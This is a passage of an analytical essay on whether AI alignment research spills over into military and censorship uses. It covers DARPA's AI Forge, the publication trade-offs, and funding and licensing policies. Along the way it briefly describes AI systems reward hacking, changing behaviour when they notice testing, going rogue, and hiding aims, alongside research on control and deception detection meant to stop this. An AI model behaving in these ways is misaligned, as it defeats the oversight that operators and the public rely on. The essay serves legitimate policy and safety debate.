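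Another reply, which began by sympathising with the objection, was that AICRAFT is basic research. It falls under 6.1, the Pentagon's category for fundamental science, while categories 6.2 and 6.3 are closer to applications. The National Science Foundation funds the same sort of work. On this view, even someone who shares the objector's values has no special reason to reject AICRAFT, unless they want to stop all basic research on alignment.

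This reply is right about published results. An army can read any published paper, so a researcher who refuses DARPA's money but publishes the same finding with a civilian grant has not kept it from the military. But the category describes how far a project is from being used, not what its funders hope to do with it. In June 2026 AE Studio circulated a DARPA announcement that asked universities what they could contribute to AI Forge, which plans projects lasting up to a year and worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), the company sees the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research "deployed into government and military applications". DARPA expects research of this kind to speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies.

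AE Studio is also selling some of its research. It describes itself as "Built for government" and lists a method called GRAM, or Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, that the marketplace of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has approved as suitable for contracts. Mike Vaiana, a researcher at the company, describes what seems to be a related method, GRAFT. It adds two small trainable parts to a language model, sends what the model learns from detected cheating into only one of them, and removes that part after training. Vaiana presents it as a way to get rid of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Civilian developers want that as much as armies do, and nothing suggests that the method has gone into a weapon. Still, the same company does basic research and offers products to the military, so little may separate its research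 from military use.

Funders also influence which questions researchers ask. AICRAFT invited almost any idea in alignment, control or interpretability. Vaiana has since announced a newer government-funded programme, again with six researchers and two-week sprints, in which researchers are asked to address one of six set questions. During the AICRAFT discussion, one reader asked whether the research was meant to make today's language models more reliable or to align future systems more capable than people. AE Studio preferred not to be too specific. The answer matters because an army needs reliable language models now, whoever else might benefit from the longer-term work.

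### Does reliable mean safe for everyone?

AE Studio's case depends on armies wanting the same kind of safety as everyone else. The best evidence of what armies want is DARPA's AI Forge agenda, which overlaps with safety research more than a sceptic might expect. DARPA asks for containment and testing methods that researchers who fear an AI takeover have also been asking for. It assumes that an AI agent may not be trustworthy, because its learned goals could differ from its operator's, and wants secure enclosures that would contain the agent anyway. These could, for example, stop an AI scientist that goes "rogue" from doing physical or digital damage. DARPA also wants tests that predict how an agent will behave in the field, since a capable agent may notice that someone is testing it and change its behaviour.

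But the agenda measures success by what the operator wants. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and several of its challenges are to build safeguards that don't reduce performance on the mission. It also mentions other people's interests, such as privacy, but an army could meet every control goal and still use its AI to do great harm. The table shows where the operator's interests coincide with everyone else's.

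| What happens | Does the operator want to prevent it? | Does everyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI pursues goals of its own | Yes | Yes |
| A drone mistakes a bus for a launcher | Usually, as it wastes a missile and brings criticism | Yes |
| A strike on a real launcher kills bystanders, as the commander expected | Only as far as law, policy or conscience requires | Yes |
| A weapon obeys an order to fire on protesters | Not if the operator gave the order | Yes |
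| A weapon misses the enemy | Yes | People disagree |

A military can therefore want reliable systems without wanting systems that are safe for everyone. Militaries will fund work to stop AI from pursuing its own goals, and some of the work to prevent mistakes. They have little reason to prevent harm that the operator accepts or intends, and they also have a reason to make weapons hit their targets more often.

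Whether safety research is worth its military spillover depends mainly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks this could kill everyone will accept a lot of spillover to prevent it, since people on both sides of every war would die. Someone who thinks the main danger is what governments will do with obedient machines will see the same research as contributing to the problem. The participants in the AICRAFT discussion never settled this question, and many of their other disagreements follow from it.

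The most ambitious case for military money came from a commenter in another discussion, who proposed that the Pentagon do alignment research itself. The commenter argued that companies resist safety work because it takes resources from making AI more capable, whereas government research would add to the total. Someone replied that safety and capability work often go together, and that engineers have learned from software security how hard it is to add protection to a finished product. If so, the Pentagon couldn't do the safety work alone and would end up working closely with the people who build the models.

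### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

Only one of these arguments is mainly about weapons. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, made it in an essay from the early 2020s. He argued that people worried about advanced AI should also pay attention to these weapons.

1. Preventing a dangerous race to build advanced AI will probably require rival armies to cooperate.
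2. Existing bodies that coordinate AI policy, such as the OECD, avoid military questions because that makes agreement easier.
3. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same problems as advanced AI, but the public and most AI researchers oppose them, and few companies profit from them yet.
4. Therefore, a treaty on autonomous weapons is the easiest place to learn how to govern advanced AI, and success would set a precedent.

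The technical problems overlap as well. Aguirre thinks that making an autonomous weapon effective may be much easier than making it lawful, and that this gap may be wider than in any other use of AI. If he is right, advances in reliability will make weapons accurate long before they make them able to identify targets they should not attack.

He also argues that better technology won't make these weapons predictable once they fight each other. An army wants to know what its own weapon will do, but if the enemy can predict it too, the enemy can exploit it. Designers will therefore give their weapons more freedom to improvise, and the weapons may react to each other too fast for people to step in. A commenter disagreed, arguing that in computer security any behaviour the designers don't understand is a likely way in for an attacker, so the safest system is the most predictable one, with randomness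 only in a few well-understood places. This argument fits software security better than battle, because an enemy who has watched a drone take the same route ten times can ambush it without finding any fault in its software.

To show how much escalation matters, Aguirre compares the soldiers whom machines might save with the people whom a nuclear war would kill. Let N be the number of soldiers who would die in a conventional war, M the deaths if the conflict turned nuclear, and p the chance of that, with one value for human armies and another for machines. The expected deaths are

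N + p(human) × M with soldiers, and p(machine) × M with machines.

Machines do more harm on balance when

p(machine) − p(human) > N / M.

If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, an increase of one in 20,000 in the chance of nuclear war cancels all the lives saved. This is a strong reason for caution if autonomous weapons make escalation more likely. But nobody can measure such small differences, and the same formula also applies to reductions in risk. If more reliable perception kept a machine from mistaking a warning shot for an attack, and so made nuclear war slightly less likely, the benefit would be just as large.

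Critics on LessWrong doubted the value of the rehearsal. One thought that advanced AI might well come out of science or commerce, which would make a treaty about warfare a poor model for governing it. He also doubted that anyone could write a workable rule, since requiring a human in the loop would achieve little if the human sat in an office pressing "confirm". Another critic feared that bad rules would use up the trust that safety advocates will need later, and wanted to see a detailed proposal before a campaign. A third pointed out that farmers and delivery companies need much the same navigation software as an armed drone, so a ban might only delay weapons that were coming anyway.

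Aguirre answered that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons either way, so the choice is between policies. He credited past agreements on biological weapons and on space with making the world more stable, and his intuition was that each international agreement makes others easier to reach. He conceded that determined groups would still get autonomous weapons, but thought amateurs much less dangerous than an open arms race between major powers. His answer about policy is convincing. The critics had a stronger case when they asked for the proposal first, because a treaty that nobody can apply would set a precedent for failure.

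Critch and the anti-war reader ask researchers to reconsider their technical work, but Aguirre instead wants them to support a rule about what armies may do with it. If such a rule held, reliability research would be less worrying, because a better detector could still help a person choose a target but not replace that person.

### A comparison with censorship

The closest parallel outside war concerns the control of information. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Their reasoning resembles the bad principal problem. Alignment methods make a model behave as someone intends, but they do not ensure that the intentions are good. A company that can train its model to withhold instructions for building a bomb can use the same technique to withhold the history of a massacre.

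There is better evidence that alignment methods aid censorship than that they aid weapons. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that a model gives "safe" answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse. About half of the questions for refusal concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is ordinary refusal training with different content. By contrast, no public account of Claude's use against Iran separates the contribution of alignment training from that of the rest of the system.

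Ball and Hackemann nonetheless reject a halt to alignment research. They cite people who reportedly killed themselves after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, criminals who could use an unprotected model, and the greater damage misaligned AI could do as it acts more independently. They also consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated because a government can censor AI without alignment, for instance by banning foreign models. This resembles the claim that armies will build AI anyway, and it has the same weakness. Alignment lets a government censor models and still benefit from them, which it could not do if it had to ban them.

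The case for continuing applies only partly to military AI. Much of alignment research protects the public from chatbots and future systems, and stopping it because armies also benefit would sacrifice that protection. But refusal training, which censors use to keep information from people, may be the last thing that stops a military model from carrying out an unlawful order. A researcher who makes refusals easier to remove helps dissidents get around censorship, but also helps armies remove a check on themselves.

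Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between models as a defence, because people who suspect one chatbot of hiding something can ask another. But competition also lets an army switch models when one refuses, and the people it targets have no say in the choice.

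## Whether the spillover should change what is published and funded

The researchers who argued over AICRAFT disagreed about how likely AI is to escape human control, but nobody has to settle that to ask what a single paper changes. Suppose a researcher has found a new method and must decide whether to publish it. Let S be the good the method does in each year that safety researchers have it, and W the harm it does in each year that armies have it. Publication gives it to safety researchers Ts years sooner than they would otherwise have had it, and to armies Tw years sooner. Publishing does more good than harm when

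S × Ts > W × Tw.

Suppose a method does 10 units of good for each year that other safety researchers have it (S) and 4 units of harm for each year that armies have it (W). If the safety researchers would otherwise have needed two years to find it and armies six months, publication does 10 × 2 = 20 units of good and 4 × 0.5 = 2 units of harm. If the safety researchers would have needed six months and armies five years, it does 5 units of good and 20 of harm, even though the method is equally useful in both cases. W can also be negative, as it probably would be for software that helps a Patriot battery recognise friendly aircraft. A funder can use the same formula, with Ts and Tw as the number of years sooner that safety researchers and armies would get the result because of a grant.

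An estimate of Tw is probably wrong if it assumes that holding a paper back achieves nothing because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that researchers should leave this reasoning out of the decision and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten teams are each a month from the same method, which armies would need three years to find by themselves. Each team can say that its own paper gives armies the method only a month sooner, but if all ten publish, armies get it nearly three years sooner.

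The rule suits a conference or a funder, which can influence many teams at once. A researcher who holds a paper back while the other nine teams publish loses the credit without making anyone safer.

### Five tests

Nobody can measure S, W, Ts or Tw, but five questions give a rough idea of them.

1. How directly can a military use the result?
2. Would commercial or defence laboratories soon find it anyway?
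3. Who could apply it?
4. Does it protect outsiders, or only serve the operator?
5. Would withholding it slow safety work more than it slows weapons?

Direct use includes removing the last obstacle to fielding a weapon, even if the researcher never thought about weapons.

The answers to the second and third questions depend on which army is involved. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The United States and China could probably rediscover most of what universities publish about recognising vehicles. An army with good engineers but no research laboratory may gain the most.

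Who benefits also depends on what the researcher releases. An idea is most useful to highly skilled readers, while finished code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford the computing to train their own. A researcher who worries about smaller armies using the work can publish the paper and withhold the trained model.

### Four lines of research compared

The scores below are the author's judgements, and no study has measured them. Each runs from 0 to 2, and a higher score means a stronger case for open publication.

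| Test | Robust image recognition | Calibration | Detecting deception in language models | Evaluating dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use is indirect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Armies would soon have it anyway | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Few new users could apply it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It protects outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Secrecy would slow safety work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

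An army could use a more robust vehicle detector with few changes. Large militaries already fund such research, but most smaller ones don't, so the second score is 1. A robust detector reduces mistaken strikes on buses but also finds more launchers, so it only partly protects outsiders.

Calibration scores higher mainly because little about it is still unpublished. Temperature scaling, for example, has been public since 2017. Calibration doesn't find targets, though it may let an army skip human review of cases where the model is confident.

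Researchers who study deception look for cases where a language model's answer conflicts with information that its internal activity shows it has. An army would want models that don't deceive it, but a deception detector doesn't help anyone hit a target. A very capable model with hidden aims would endanger everybody. The existing methods are also incomplete, and improving them will take many people, so secrecy would greatly slow progress.

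Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. A government could use the same tests to pick the best model for an attack, but it could also find the best one by trying the models. Secrecy does less harm here than in research on deception, because researchers can publish the method and keep the questions private.

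The first score for deception is the least certain of these scores. If fear of hidden objectives is the main reason language models are kept out of weapons, a good deception detector would bring those weapons below the fielding threshold. The score would then fall from 2 to 0 and the total from 8 to 6, which would put deception behind evaluations. The Pentagon's rule that it must adopt new models within 30 days suggests that this fear is not preventing much adoption, at least outside weapons.

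Adding up the scores treats the five tests as independent and equally important, which they aren't. For example, if every army would have a method within a month anyway, it hardly matters how directly they could use it. Still, only robust image recognition looks like a serious candidate for restraint, and even there it may be better to withhold a detector already trained on aerial images of military vehicles than to withhold the method.

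### Arguments about secrecy

The existing debate is mostly about the danger that safety research will help companies build more capable AI, rather than more effective weapons. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) first sets out the benefits of publishing: more people can build on the work, newcomers can find it, critics can correct it, and researchers check their results more carefully when they expect readers.

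But the post also describes three ways that interpretability could make AI more capable. It might directly produce a better design, although the post's authors knew of no case where trying to make a network more interpretable had done so. It might inspire other people's designs, as two papers said Anthropic's work on induction heads, a mechanism that language models use to continue repeated patterns, had inspired theirs. Or it might let engineers test changes faster. One prompt for the post was H3, a language-model design that some safety researchers saw as a capability gain from interpretability. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one of the post's authors recalled that worry but thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

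Publishing interpretability research may have done little harm so far only because interpretability doesn't work very well yet. Hobbhahn and Chan expect its value for alignment and its value for capability to grow together. They also expect a few findings to matter far more than the rest, so publishing five minor results without harm is weak evidence that publishing a major one would be safe, and publication can't be reversed.

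One proposal is to match the audience to the risk. A researcher would first send a fundamental insight to a few trusted people in a private document. Safer results could go to wider audiences, from a forum where many readers care about alignment to a preprint server to a large conference. Under this proposal, methods that only detect whether a model represents some concept are considered less risky to publish, and another example of a known mechanism the least risky.

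Most of these steps limit how many people notice a result. That might be enough to avoid helping a busy engineer at an AI company, who reads what colleagues are talking about. But a defence laboratory can pay someone to read an obscure forum, so only keeping the result in a private document offers much protection against armies. That step also hinders safety research the most.

Some of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted wanted more secrecy. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favoured a large interpretability community whose members shared results freely with each other but not with outsiders. Another, named only as Lucius, thought that understanding a network well enough to align it would also teach people how to build a better one. He compared this to quantum mechanics, which can't be split into a part for bombs and a part for reactors. If he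 is right, nobody can pick out the harmless results in advance. Harmless work is easier to identify when the concern is weapons, because a tank detector and a deception detector are separate projects with different users.

The best argument for openness is that tools improve through wide use. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a reader quoted someone who compared interpretability software to cars, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them. On this view, interpretability tools will stay bad if they are kept secret. The person quoted would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years later, everyone could look inside their own models fairly easily. This is a good reason to publish deception detectors, which need that sort of testing, but a weaker reason to publish a simple trick that works the first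 time.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publishing works well for software flaws because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. It works worse for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing works worst for technologies like uranium enrichment, because centrifuge plans don't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

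The paper treats publishing AI research as riskier than disclosing software flaws, because the weaknesses that AI exploits can be harder to fix. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, and no software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices. The paper tentatively concludes that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases where AI research could be misused. It leaves out military instability and the ordinary benefits of open science, so a finding that publication would reduce security is not by itself a reason to withhold research.

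In war it is harder to say who the attacker is, because a tank detector can help an invader destroy the defending army or help the defenders stop the invasion. Adversarial patches behave somewhat like software flaws, since an army with its own engineers can retrain its detector in days or weeks. But civilians who live beside a missile launcher cannot make a similar fix when somebody else's targeting improves. The fourth test is therefore about outsiders instead of defenders.

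### Two attempts to limit sharing

MIRI, a California nonprofit that was among the first to work on alignment, announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research in its *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018). Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular benefit to safety. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy useful, if only because others could see its effects.

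MIRI (2024) reported that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and had started moving towards public awareness and governance in 2023. That doesn't show that its secrecy policy failed. Outsiders saw little of the research, so they can't tell whether the policy kept dangerous ideas from spreading, slowed the work by cutting off criticism, or made no difference because there was little to hide.

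Guest and colleagues suggest a narrower rule. When a finding could both reduce risk and speed up dangerous capabilities, researchers might share it only with people who are building safeguards, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. Guest and colleagues think this will often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes the finding harder to check and build on.

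Another weakness of sharing a finding through a national institute is that the country's own army would probably still get it, since the institute and the army belong to the same government. The White House's 2025 plan, for example, paired America's AI standards centre with DARPA. Sharing this way would keep the finding from foreign armies for a while, so it affects which army benefits more than whether one does. That may be a good reason to do it for someone who trusts the country's army.

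### Choosing what to work on

By the time a researcher decides whether to publish, most of the work is done. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thinks most work that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. He cares more about which projects people choose than about publication rules. Stephen Casper, another researcher they consulted, thinks it is often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish.

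Guest and colleagues recommend that funders support the projects that reduce large-scale risks the most relative to how much they increase AI's usefulness. Companies already pay to make AI more useful, so public money adds more elsewhere. The paper's examples include stopping AI systems from seeking more power than they need, detecting unfamiliar behaviour that might signal a new danger, and building small misaligned models to study. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that the paper's reviewers sometimes disagreed with these examples.

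Military demand strengthens the case for funding research that protects people from harm a system's operator would accept. Such research adds less to weapons, and an army is less likely to have paid for it if the funder had not.

A funder also needs to know whether a project improves safety or only makes AI more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores on ordinary capability tests into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely results on each safety test tracked that score across many models. Results on many of the safety tests tracked it strongly, so a company could report progress on safety simply because its newest model was more capable.

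Calibration shows how much depends on the choice of test. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's confidence and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time, and always reports a confidence of 0.6, scores

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 confidence has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 scores 0.09. Both have a calibration error of zero, so the whole improvement comes from accuracy. In *Safetywashing*, the Brier score correlated closely with general capability, while a direct measure of calibration error did not.

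However, the method can't identify military spillover. A better detector for vehicles in aerial images may be unrelated to a model's general ability and still be very useful to an army. A strong correlation with general ability also doesn't make a safety test worthless, since a more capable model may really be safer in that respect. A similar study for weapons would have to compare results on safety tests with performance on military tasks, and armies rarely publish data on that performance.

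Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would choose research by the kind of power it gives people. They propose a programme called worst-case AI safety, which would seek to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over what AI systems do. (*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the name instead for preventing suffering on a vast scale.) Besides robustness, they mention AI control, which tries to keep a system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. The idea applies only partly to weapons. Containing an AI without making it more obedient gives a bad commander little new power over it, but may also make officers willing to use a system they had been afraid to use.

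They also want every technical paper on alignment to include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people could misuse the method. They would extend tests of AI systems to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal a model, as well as by ordinary users.

Experience with similar statements is discouraging. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of the ethics statements that researchers wrote for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2020, which found that most were superficial and stressed the benefits. Under the 2026 guidelines for ICML, another leading conference, authors may still use a standard sentence when the ethical effects of their work are well established. A misuse assessment would need questions that a standard sentence can't answer, such as which armies could apply the method within a year and what they use now.

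Some research may even be safe to do with a rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall and colleagues weighed whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They concluded that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems may be suitable subjects. Neither makes a weapon more accurate, and keeping a verification method secret would defeat its purpose, because both sides have to trust it. As with nuclear locks, though, an idea simple enough to explain in a speech is much easier to share than practical know-how. Checking a rival's claims might also require access to computers that the rival wants to keep private.

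### Funding terms, licences and review boards

The most demanding option is to refuse military money. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) recommends this where possible and suggests civilian grants, professional societies and trustworthy foundations instead. It rejects the argument that basic research is too far from any use to matter. It draws on a study of Pentagon grant announcements from 2007 to 2023. In some of these, the department asked for long-term relationships with universities, or for training students "for the defense workforce". So even if a grant's only research output is papers that anyone can read, it may also train people and set research topics.

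Researchers who refuse military funding may have few other federal sources, though. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to about $4.3 billion in 2023, or 95% of the federal total. They acknowledge that a student on a visa or a junior researcher may have much less freedom to refuse than a professor.

A researcher might instead accept the funding but insist on the right to publish. Universities can often secure this right, because American policy since 1985 has generally left federally funded basic research free of publication restrictions. Publishing protects academic freedom and lets safety researchers everywhere use the result, but it doesn't reduce spillover, because every army can read the paper. The right to publish is therefore worth insisting on for research on detecting deception, but much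 less so for research on robust image recognition.

Licence terms can forbid military use of code or a trained model, but they don't cover the ideas behind it, and a foreign army has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama to build a tool called ChatBIT. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT among AI systems demonstrated for military use. Days after the Reuters report, Meta said it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. A licence may still deter a domestic company that depends on contracts and courts, though the owner can change the terms.

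Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities and companies to disclose military funding, separate civilian work from military work, and keep students out of classified projects unless the students clearly opt in. They note that many institutions once declared such policies but have quietly moved away from them. More tentatively, they say review boards "could be considered" to examine the civil and military implications of AI projects, as existing boards do for biosafety and experiments on people.

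A review board could act before the work starts, when changing a project is easy, and could apply one rule to many teams, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. But its job would be harder than that of a biosafety committee, which can inspect a laboratory and its containers, because it would have to guess what foreign armies will do with an idea. Reviewing everything would delay much harmless research, so the board would do better to examine the few projects with a direct military use for armies that couldn't have found the method themselves.

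Withholding results also carries a political risk. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments may restrict publication and researchers' travel to keep a military advantage. If researchers declare their own results too dangerous to share, they may strengthen the case for such restrictions. A government could then reserve the results for its military, which is the use those researchers wanted to prevent.

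### Has weapons use ever changed a decision?

There seems to be no public case of anyone withholding alignment research, or refusing to fund it, because it might improve weapons. Some cases may have gone unreported, since researchers rarely announce that they have dropped a project.

The nearest examples differ in important ways. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University soon published their own version to show that copying it was easy. MIRI's policy and the debate over interpretability were about the pace of AI progress. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to supply models for certain uses but offered to do reliability research with the department.

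Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after its workers campaigned against the military project in 2018. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit the campaign with slowing Google's move towards military work, though the company later signed a cloud contract with the Israeli government and military. The decision concerned a contract for work on drone footage rather than the publication or funding of research, and Maven continued with other suppliers. Meanwhile, Google researchers were helping to write defences for DARPA's robustness programme.
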